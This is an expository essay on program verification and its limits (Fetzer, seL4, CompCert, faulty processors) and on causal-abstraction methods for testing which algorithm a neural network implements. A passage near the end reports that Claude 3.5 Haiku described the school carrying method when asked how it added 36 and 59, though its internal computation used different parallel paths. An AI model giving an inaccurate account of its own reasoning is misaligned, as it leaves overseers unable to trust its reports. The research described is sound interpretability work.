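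The proof in this example has no mistake. It shows that two formal descriptions agree, and Smith thinks computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He still values the exercise, because people who try to write a precise specification often discover what they forgot to say. But no specification can include everything. In his example, a buyer ordering a refrigerator by contract specifies its temperature, volume and price, but doesn't think to say that it must not fling projectiles when someone opens the door.

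Ordinary testing can reveal that a specification is wrong, as it did when one try revealed the 1 and 14. Simulation is less reliable, because a simulator uses the designers' model of the world. A simulator built for the 1960 system would probably have left out the moonrise. Smith therefore thinks only use in the real setting tests the model. For a system that controls missiles, he hoped such a test would never happen.

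### Fetzer's argument

Smith was concerned with the gap between the designers' model and the world around the computer, while the philosopher James Fetzer pointed to a gap inside the computer. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that an algorithm is a logical structure that can be the subject of a proof, but a program in a running computer is a physical cause. Because we learn what physical causes do from experience, he argued, we can never know with the certainty of a theorem what a running program will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

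Fetzer's main target was a sentence by Hoare. As Barwise quotes it, Hoare claimed that one could in principle discover from a program's text, by deduction alone, all the consequences of executing it. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

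Ten verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and saying that nobody in their field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had in effect promised one. He denied having called verification useless, and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a machine will do.

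By then the two sides agreed on more than their letters suggest. Barwise noticed that Fetzer's more thoughtful critics defended verification as a branch of science, which gave up the certainty that Hoare seemed to claim. Barwise preferred to call it applied mathematics. Astronomers prove theorems about a model of the solar system, and these apply to the planets as far as the model fits them. Likewise, the theorem about exchanging X and Y is about a mathematical model of a computer. Barwise calls forgetting this the Fallacy of Identification, and he thinks Fetzer avoided it better than his opponents did, at least for computers. But he sees no reason to trust models of computers less than other models. He thinks they are "in above average shape" because people built computers and understand them fairly well.

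Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, tries to refute Fetzer by pointing out that verification compares a program with a specification. Every program meets a specification that is logically true, such as "the output is 5 or it is not 5", and the proof takes one step. So it is possible to verify a program, even one running on real hardware. This refutes the claim that no statement about a physical program can have a proof, but only because the specification rules nothing out. Fetzer's argument is about specifications that a machine could fail to meet, and Ladkin's example gives no reason to think that we can know by proof alone that a machine meets one of those. Ladkin's more useful point is that asking whether a program is correct requires saying what it should do, and Fetzer left specifications out of his argument.

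In 2015 the logician Selmer Bringsjord compared Fetzer to someone who uses a rule of inference to argue against that same rule. The comparison seems unfair to the modest version of Fetzer's claim, which rules out certainty about physical events without casting doubt on logic.

Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He observes that E = mc² is also a theorem about a mathematical model, and that it has had dramatic physical effects. All such models simplify. Programmers normally assume that the compiler works and that no component has melted, and each assumption needs some check, though not necessarily a proof.

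*Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)* (1992) argues that a proof about an algorithm cannot establish that a program is trustworthy, because the proof assumes things that are false of real computers. Unlimited integers are one example. But Hoare's axioms for max + 1 show that one can often replace a false assumption with a true one and redo the proof.

The blogger egdaylight still defends Fetzer's distinction. He objects when verification researchers promise that whatever they prove about a program "will actually hold when the program runs", because the proof is about a mathematical program, while the program that runs is physical. He also thinks verification has much to offer in practice.

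The theorem about exchanging X and Y is entirely about G, the abstract rule. It applies to a physical computer only if the matching condition for implementation, f(F(p)) = G(f(p)), holds for that computer, which is an empirical claim, as Fetzer said. But the claim is the same for every program that runs on the same kind of processor. A proof therefore replaces a separate doubt about each program with one shared doubt about the processor's instructions, which millions of people test every day.

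### From source code to the processor

De Millo and colleagues complained in 1979 that nobody had verified even one working system. Thirty years later, a group in Australia led by Gerwin Klein finished verifying seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers proved that the C code never does anything that its specification forbids. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse, whereas designing and writing the kernel took about two. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof, and the developers found another 144 while working on the proof.

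The group also listed its assumptions, which were that the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code all worked as expected. When Paulson asked Klein what his group still tests, given the proof, Klein said that they test the parts that the proof assumes are correct and the configurations it doesn't cover. They also test verified code to see how fast it runs and whether its interface is the one they meant to specify.

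Assuming that the compiler works is risky, because a mistake in translating source code into processor instructions can break a program whose source code is correct. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that its translation preserves what the program does. In 2009, the compiler and its proof together were about 42,000 lines, written for the proof assistant Coq, and had taken about three person-years.

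The proof has the same form as the matching condition. CompCert's developers define when a state of the source program matches a state of the machine code. Then they prove that if two states match and the source program takes a step, the machine code reaches a state that matches the new one. On a simple processor, the line X := X + Y might become four instructions: load X, load Y, add them, and store the sum. The states need not match after the second or third instruction, just as the counter's voltages need not stand for a number while its flip-flops are switching. But here the source program and the machine code are both mathematical objects, so a proof can establish the match without any measurement. The guarantee applies only to programs whose behavior the C language defines, which excludes, for instance, a program that writes past the end of an array.

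Researchers at the University of Utah tested this guarantee with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and checked whether the results agreed. In the three years to 2011, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed at times and silently produced wrong code at others. This included CompCert, but its failures came only from a part that the proof did not cover.

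One of the CompCert bugs illustrates Fetzer's point. One PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit offset, which cannot go below −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor left out this limit, so the compiler produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The theorem was true of the model, but no real PowerPC could execute the instruction, and the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it. After the developers fixed these problems, the researchers tested CompCert on random programs for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. Paulson, who also mentions bugs in CompCert's unverified parts, concludes that people do not seem to find bugs in verified code. This is good evidence that a proof removes most of the errors within its scope, although random programs may not resemble the ones people write.

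An alternative to verifying the compiler is to check each of its outputs against the source. *The Code Validation Tool (CVT)* (Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, 1998) describes a program that does this. The compiler's developers can keep changing it, whereas a proof about the compiler itself covers only one version. In 2013 the seL4 group used a similar method on their compiled kernel, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct.

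CakeML is a verified compiler for a language in the ML family. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so their theorem also covers the compiler's machine code. In 2019 they added a small processor called Silver and proved that its design, written in the hardware language Verilog, carries out the instructions the compiler relies on. For programs on Silver, the proofs therefore connect the source code to a description of the circuit.

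Commercial processor designs can contain mistakes. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip looked up part of each answer in a table, and five entries were missing. Every Pentium of that design had the same gap, so comparing the chips with each other would not have revealed it. A proof about the design could have, and manufacturers have since used proofs to check their arithmetic circuits.

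### Where the chain ends

Silver's proof stops at the Verilog text. Another program, which can also be verified, turns that text into a layout of components and wires. A factory then makes the chip, and no theorem covers this step. Each chip differs slightly from the next, factory tests miss some defects, and other defects appear only as the chip ages.

A particle or a weak cell can flip a bit stored in memory, so servers keep extra bits to correct most single-bit errors. A 2009 study of Google's machines found that more than 8% of memory modules had at least one error in a year.

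The noise margins of a sound circuit make a random error extremely unlikely at any given step, but a defective processor core can get the same calculation wrong repeatedly without reporting an error, which makes the defect harder to detect. In 2021, engineers at Meta traced some missing files to a core that calculated 1.1^53 as 0. The whole-number part should have been 156, and the same core calculated 1.1^52 correctly. The software used this calculation to work out a file's size, so it treated the file as empty when the answer was 0. A valid proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the loss, because the core did not execute the software correctly.

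Companies that run very large numbers of processors have estimated how common such cores are. Google reported in 2021 that it found a few for every several thousand machines. Alibaba tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that 3.61 in every 10,000 produced silent errors. Graphics processors also produce silent errors. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 of them, it attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. These figures count only the errors that someone noticed, so the true rates must be higher.

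Operators respond by regularly testing each core on problems with known answers, or by running important calculations on two cores. Some results are also easy to check. For example, anyone given two factors of a large number can multiply them on a different machine, which takes far less work than finding them.

### Wrong specification, wrong program or faulty machine

Philosophers use the word "miscomputation" for cases in which a computing system does not do what it should. The author of the 1979 letter separated bugs in a program from errors in its specification. If we add physical faults, we get the following division:

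| What is wrong | Example | Can a proof about the program reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification, or the model behind it | Returning 1 and 14 as the factors of 14 | No, though someone may notice while writing the specification |
| The program | Exchanging two numbers by addition on a machine that stays at 255 | Yes, if the model of the machine includes the limit |
| The device | A core that calculates 1.1^53 as 0 | No |

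Smith also describes a physical fault that is more like the moonrise incident. A faulty chip in another American warning system put random digits into the count of incoming missiles, causing another false alarm.

The same error can fall into different rows, depending on which description we take as the standard. Each faulty Pentium did exactly what its circuit diagram required, but judged by the rules of division, the diagram itself was a wrong program. The counter with the broken wire is likewise faulty only relative to what someone built it to do. We can therefore recognise a miscomputation only by comparing the device with a specification that does not come from its behavior, which engineers have because they wrote it.

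How errors divide among the rows affects what is worth verifying. egdaylight quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote in 2020 that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, most accidents belong in the first row, where proofs help least. But her claim is only about accidents, and bugs that crash a program or let an intruder in are often in the second row. The 144 defects in seL4 suggest how many second-row bugs testing can miss.

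Barwise distinguishes the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which also includes the surroundings and the users. He thinks we have good models of computers but poor ones of people, since a model of a user might have to include what she believes about the program and how well she handles a mouse. Smith describes a false alarm that began when an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer, which happened to take over automatically when the main machine had trouble. The program and the hardware may both have worked perfectly. A proof could have ruled out this failure only if someone had specified which tapes an operator might load.

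## Testing a proposed algorithm by intervening on the system

Nobody wrote a specification for the brain or for the internal workings of a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's connection strengths until its outputs are good enough, and nobody chooses the resulting algorithm. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood, to test how well those methods can reveal how a system works.

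### A microprocessor studied like a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon, and traced all 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. Their simulator gives the voltage on every wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it and treated each game as if it were an animal's behavior. Unlike any recording of a brain, their data had no noise or gaps.

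In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a processor in turn and checked whether three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped one or two games. The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and which games need a particular one depends on which operations each game uses while it starts. A neuroscientist might call a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", but that name would misdescribe what it does.

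They also recorded from the chip, counting each switch from off to on as if a nerve cell had fired. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of brain regions, but the chip's rhythms are by-products of the computation. They also used Granger causality, a statistical method that counts one signal as influencing another if its past helps to predict the other's future. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

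The best results came from summarising the activity of all the transistors as six patterns that vary over time. Two of the patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. These signals are real and important, but someone who knew about them would still not know that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends the contents of two registers to an adder and stores the sum.

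Jonas and Kording admit that a brain is not a processor, but most of the differences they list should make the processor easier to understand. It is deterministic, has one type of transistor, and has far fewer parts. They attribute the failure partly to the fact that starting a game uses many operations at once, which makes damage to one part hard to interpret. The lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also think that someone who already had the right structure as a hypothesis could test it fairly easily.

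Disabling a transistor is an intervention, but it tests only whether the transistor matters. Removing the ones flip-flop from the two-bit counter would stop the count, but so would removing the power supply. Forcing that flip-flop's output high and checking the next number tests whether it holds the ones bit. Designing that test requires a proposed algorithm and a mapping from its variables to parts of the device.

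### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. It compares two causal models, each of which consists of a list of variables and a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules with fixed values. Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. A function τ translates the states of L into states of H, and a second function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The condition is

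τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

We compute the left-hand side by intervening on the detailed model, running it, and translating the result. We compute the right-hand side by translating the intervention, applying it to the simple model, and running that. The equation has the same form as f(F(p)) = G(f(p)), the matching condition for implementation, with an intervention in place of a starting state. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the two models must give the same answers on ordinary inputs too.

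In constructive abstraction, the most useful special case, each variable of H has its own group of variables in L. The groups do not overlap, and each has its own mapping. Some variables in L may belong to no group. Chalmers's combinatorial state automata impose a similar requirement on physical parts.

L is a mathematical model, and Geiger, Harding and Icard say that any precise claim about a physical object has to start with one. An artificial network is easy to model because its connection weights are known and a researcher can set any internal value exactly. A model of a child's brain would itself be a scientific hypothesis, and errors in it could invalidate the test.

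### A network small enough to check by hand

In 1983 the psychologist David Premack described a task that is now a standard test of abstract thinking in animals and infants. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, sameness or difference. The answer is yes if the objects within each pair match, or if the objects within each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can.

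One obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is true if the first pair matches, and B2 is true if the second pair does. The answer is yes if B1 and B2 have the same value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that does the task for inputs of 0 and 1. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and replaces a negative total with zero. The four units of the first layer compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3. If the first pair matches, the first two units are both 0, and if it doesn't, one of them is 1. Let a be the sum of the first two units and b the sum of the last two. The second layer computes a − b, b − a, a and b, and the output is

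y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b).

The network's answer is "alike" if y is 0 and "not alike" if y is positive. The minus signs before 0.99 are essential, because with plus signs two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, making the answer "not alike" when it should be "alike". A larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also subtracts the corresponding terms.

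| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | not alike |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | not alike |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | alike |

All four answers are right, but a lookup table would give the same answers. The claim to test is that the first two units of the first layer represent B1 and the last two represent B2, with a pair meaning "true" when its two units are equal.

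Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base input. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "not alike". Then run the network on a source input, (0, 0, 1, 1), in which both pairs match. Finally, run the base input again, but when the first layer has finished, replace its last two units with the values they had on the source input:

| Run | First layer | Second layer | y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
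|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not alike | B1 true, B2 false: not alike |
| Source (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | alike | B1 true, B2 true: alike |
| Base, with the source's last two units | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | alike | B1 true, B2 set to true: alike |

The output flips, as the algorithm predicts. This test is an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state with the one the system would have had on a different input. Many researchers call it activation patching.

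This test is less demanding than it looks, because after the swap the whole first layer happens to match the source run, so the network had to give the source's answer. A better test keeps the same source but uses the base input (1, 0, 1, 0), in which neither pair matches. Both inputs give "alike" when we run them normally. After the swap, the first layer is 1, 0, 0, 0 and y is 0.01, so the answer is "not alike". The algorithm predicts this too, since B1 is false and B2 is now true. Neither normal run gave this answer, so the network must have combined information about the first pair from one run with information about the second pair from the other.

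The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for each variable. We don't need to try them all, because y depends only on a and b, and the table of four cases covers every result. For the larger network, whose inputs are three shapes, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked the match with a program. Replacing one variable allows 6,561 (81²) combinations of base and source, and replacing both from separate sources allows 531,441 (81³).

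Copying values from a real run also keeps the test within the states that the mapping covers. Suppose we set the last two hidden units to 5 and 5. Equal values would mean that the second pair matches, but b is now 10, so if the first pair matches, y is 0.1 and the answer is "not alike". This does not refute the algorithm under the definition, because no input makes both units positive and the mapping leaves such states out. A successful test therefore doesn't show how the network would behave in those states.

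### Why the activations needed rotating

Someone designed the weights of that network to fit the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that had learned the task by training. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects they had never received, but their weights did not show how they did it.

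The researchers first looked for groups of neighboring neurons that held B1 and B2. They scored each candidate by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Since there are only two answers, guessing would score about 50%. The best groups scored 60%.

Individual neurons in a trained network often carry information about several things at once. A much simpler network from the same paper shows how this can hide an algorithm. It computes AND, so its answer should be true only if both inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

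h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive. Suppose that h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy over the first input's variable. The algorithm then has two true values, so the answer should be "true".

| Run | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
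| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base, with the source's h1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base, with the source's first rotated coordinate | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Copying h1 fails because the first input also contributes to h2, with a weight of 0.34, and copying h1 leaves h2 unchanged. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we plot h1 and h2 as a point on a plane and rotate the axes by the same angle, the new coordinates are x1 and x2. We can then copy the first coordinate, rotate the axes back, and run the rest of the network. The answer is now "true". The network computed the same thing throughout, and the first test failed only because it assumed that each variable had its own neuron.

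A layer with 16 neurons has far too many possible rotations to try by hand. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. The researcher picks a layer, a proposed algorithm, and the number of coordinates that each variable may occupy. Let R be the rotation, and let h_base and h_source be the layer's activations (the values of its units) on the two inputs. The swap gives the layer the new activations

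R⁻¹(K R h_base + S R h_source),

where S keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable and K keeps only the others. The network runs on from there, and the search compares its answer with the one the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap. If they differ, the search adjusts R slightly. Neither the network nor the algorithm changes.

The rotation and the assignment of coordinates together form an alignment map, a function that re-expresses a network's internal activations as the variables of a proposed algorithm. Some coordinates may belong to no variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these coordinates as holding activity that does not affect the behavior under study.

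For the first hidden layer, the best accuracies were:

| Proposed intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Best groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 50% | 46% |

All three algorithms solve the task, so the outputs cannot show which one the network uses. The swap results are evidence against the third algorithm, which stores the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. They are consistent with the first and second, which are compatible because a network that holds both comparisons also holds one of them. The accuracy for both comparisons never exceeded 67% in the second hidden layer and was close to chance in the third layer, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine them.

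These are the best of three searches, and the researchers measured them on the same swaps they had used to find the rotation, which favors high scores. To see what the search could achieve alone, they also ran it on networks with random weights, which do the task no better than chance. The search could not raise the accuracy when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence in a network with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, but weaker evidence in a very large one.

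### Finding out what a variable contains

Even a perfect score can leave doubt about what the network has stored. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction, so not playing instruments implies not playing sitars.

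The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether there is a negation. The search found a rotation with 100% accuracy in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. A second rotation, applied within the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between the words, made it possible to swap the identity of one word on its own with 97 or 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side, so that the relation could still be worked out from them later.

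The same check on the equality network gave 50 or 51%, which is chance, so its coordinates for "the first pair matches" contained no usable record of the first object. In that network, the variable seems to be sameness itself, separate from the objects that are the same. This is surprising because some psychologists had argued that networks of this kind could not learn such a relation in a way that extends to new objects.

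The original search requires researchers to try different numbers of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns the number along with the rotation, which makes the method practical for much larger networks. The paper applies this version to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, as it answers whether a price lies between two others. The swaps gave evidence that Alpaca checks the lower and upper limits separately and then combines the results.

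### Implementation relative to a set of translations

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation using the two steps in these experiments. The first step translates the system's variables into new ones with an invertible function, so no information is lost. The second groups the new variables, as in constructive abstraction. Under their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some allowed translation of the system.

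Whether the trained equality network implements the algorithm depends on which translations we allow between its neurons and the algorithm's variables. It does if we allow rotations, but not if we allow no translation, since no group of neurons came close to matching the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if we allow every invertible function, then under mild conditions a network implements every algorithm that gives the right answers.

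A small circuit with the same four inputs as the equality task and two inner gates, D1 and D2, shows what a looser translation allows. D1 outputs 1 if the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No gate checks whether the second pair matches, but we can deduce this from D1 and D2, because the second pair matches exactly when they are equal. An invertible translation therefore turns the values of D1 and D2 into those of B1 and B2, so by the definition this circuit implements the same algorithm as the network above.

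The interventions look much less natural after this translation. To set B1 to "true" while leaving B2 alone, one has to hold D1 at 1 and replace D2 with a gate that compares only the third and fourth inputs. In the hand-built network, the same change means setting two units to zero.

Most researchers who study language models allow only linear translations, such as rotations. One reason is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so later parts of the network can easily use information that lies along a fixed direction. This restriction could exclude structures that a network uses. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of a pattern gave the symbol while its size gave the position in the sequence, and no rotation can separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable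 in a large pretrained language model that needed a nonlinear translation.

They are still inclined to accept the permissive definition, because we can learn from any successful translation, however strange, how to control the system in terms of the algorithm's variables. They think many true claims about implementation explain very little, and the circuit with D1 and D2 may be an example. This keeps the definition simple, but it moves the hard question of which translations to prefer from the theory of implementation to the theory of explanation.

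### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Researchers can also look for an algorithm without proposing one first. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released the year before. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using "features", patterns that each tend to be active for a recognisable kind of input. For a given prompt, they drew a diagram of which features influenced which. They tested such diagrams by suppressing groups of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output changed as the diagram predicted.

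In one example, the model adds 36 and 59. To identify the relevant features, the researchers plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the total by combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits and has a feature for sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the total must end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

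When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They found no sign of this method in the diagram. Anthropic's summary for general readers suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in a single step through training to predict the next word. That training did not require the model's explanations to match its calculations.

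The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete. The features belong to the second network, which only approximates the first. The researchers say their diagrams gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Suppressing a feature also tests only one link in a diagram at a time, whereas the swaps in the equality network tested a whole algorithm.

In February 2025, a month before Anthropic's study, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that several other language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a coil like a spring, and add by manipulating it, according to IAIFI, an American research institute for physics and AI. Distance along the coil gives a number's approximate size, and position around a turn of ten gives its last digit. They also used causal interventions to check this. The helix therefore carries the same two kinds of information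 as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the two studies describe the steps of the addition differently.

The result about the model's explanation concerns one small model from 2024. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey tested newer Claude models. He added a pattern representing a particular concept to their activations, then asked whether they detected an unusual thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, named the right concept in about 20% of trials. Lindsey could score the models' reports about themselves because he had added the pattern and so knew the correct answer.

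## When a successful test does not identify the computation

A perfect score on interchange interventions shows that at least one alignment map makes a network match a proposed algorithm. The match may not be unique, since another algorithm or another group of units might score just as well. The map might also fail on kinds of input that were not used to find it. People who say that a network "runs" an algorithm usually mean that a match exists, that it is the only one, and that it holds for new kinds of input, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

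### A match that always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed almost every limit on the alignment map. It only had to be invertible and to translate each layer separately. They proved that a network then matches every algorithm for its task, much as Putnam had argued that a rock implements every automaton. The theorem has five conditions:

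1. It is possible to list the inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite texts.
2. Different inputs always give a layer different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activations would make the rest of the network give any chosen answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
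5. The network already gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for an untrained transformer, the kind of network behind language models, if its activations are exact real numbers. Real computers round their numbers, so the theorem strictly applies only to an idealised network.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The proposed algorithm stores the first bit in a variable B and then compares B with the second bit. We number the network's four ordinary states in some layer from 1 to 4, for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in that order. The alignment map translates each state into its number written twice, so the state for (1, 1) becomes [4, 4]. We assign the first number to B and leave the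 second spare. Each number identifies the whole input, so the first number determines B regardless of what the network does with the first bit.

Now take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy over B. The pair [1, 1] becomes [4, 1], which no input produces, so we may still choose which activations [4, 1] stands for. The algorithm now has B = 1 and a second bit of 0, so its answer is 1. We therefore pick some unused activations from which the rest of the network also answers 1. We can do the same for every other mixed pair:

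| First number (for B) | Second number 1 | Second number 2 | Second number 3 | Second number 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (network) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 (network) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 (network) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (network) |

The network itself supplies only the four marked answers. We supplied the other twelve by choosing the map.

A different algorithm for XOR uses B to store whether both bits are 1, and answers 1 if at least one bit is 1 and B is false. For this algorithm, [4, 1] should give 0, so we let it stand for activations that lead to 0. The same network therefore matches both algorithms perfectly. The method still works with infinitely many inputs, because the mixed pairs are countable and the activations that lead to any given answer are uncountable, so there is always an unused one for the next pair.

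The fifth condition is needed because the map has no effect without a swap. Translating a state and then translating it back restores the original activations, so the marked answers must already be correct. "Any algorithm" in the theorem therefore means any algorithm that computes the same function as the network.

### High scores from untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but a search might never find it. To see whether one would, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiments on the equality task, in which a network determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They compared maps that used individual neurons, maps that used rotations, and a small invertible neural network that could bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

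With rotations, the researchers found the same pattern as the original study. The two algorithms that compare objects within pairs scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third. This time the researchers scored the maps on swaps they had kept out of the search, which makes the original result more convincing. The rotation scores had seemed to show where the network held its comparisons, but with the most flexible map both algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated a location.

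Sutter and colleagues then tried untrained networks with random weights. The best of five runs with the most complex map scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. But flexible maps don't always succeed. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% even with the invertible network. They suspect that their map was too small, since the first object seemed recoverable from the activations.

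The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of the Pythia models tested, which had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet the search found maps with 100% accuracy for untrained models of every size, and the two smallest models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of these small models become too similar to one another for the map to extract the necessary information. If so, the score depends on how much of the input can still be recovered from a layer, and an untrained network may preserve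 the input very well.

These results are consistent with the theorem's fifth condition even though an untrained model does not solve the task, as the XOR table shows. A network that always answers 0 is wrong on two of the four ordinary inputs. But if some activations would make its later layers answer 1, a map can still make it answer correctly on all twelve pairs of different inputs. It would then score 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, on a test that used all sixteen pairs, and 100% on one that never swapped an input with itself. With 1,000 inputs, only 1,000 of the million pairs combine an input with itself, so such a network could score at least 99.9%.

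So the untrained language models get a perfect score on the usual test of causal abstraction but do not satisfy its definition, which also covers runs without any swap. Sutter and colleagues accept this when they explain their fifth condition: no algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of a network that fails it. Researchers can easily exclude such cases by reporting how well the network does without interventions, but this check does not help with a network that has learned the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to get the sentences right after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start, so its score alone did not show that the model was learning.

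### Many explanations of one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had 18 connections, so there were only 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep.

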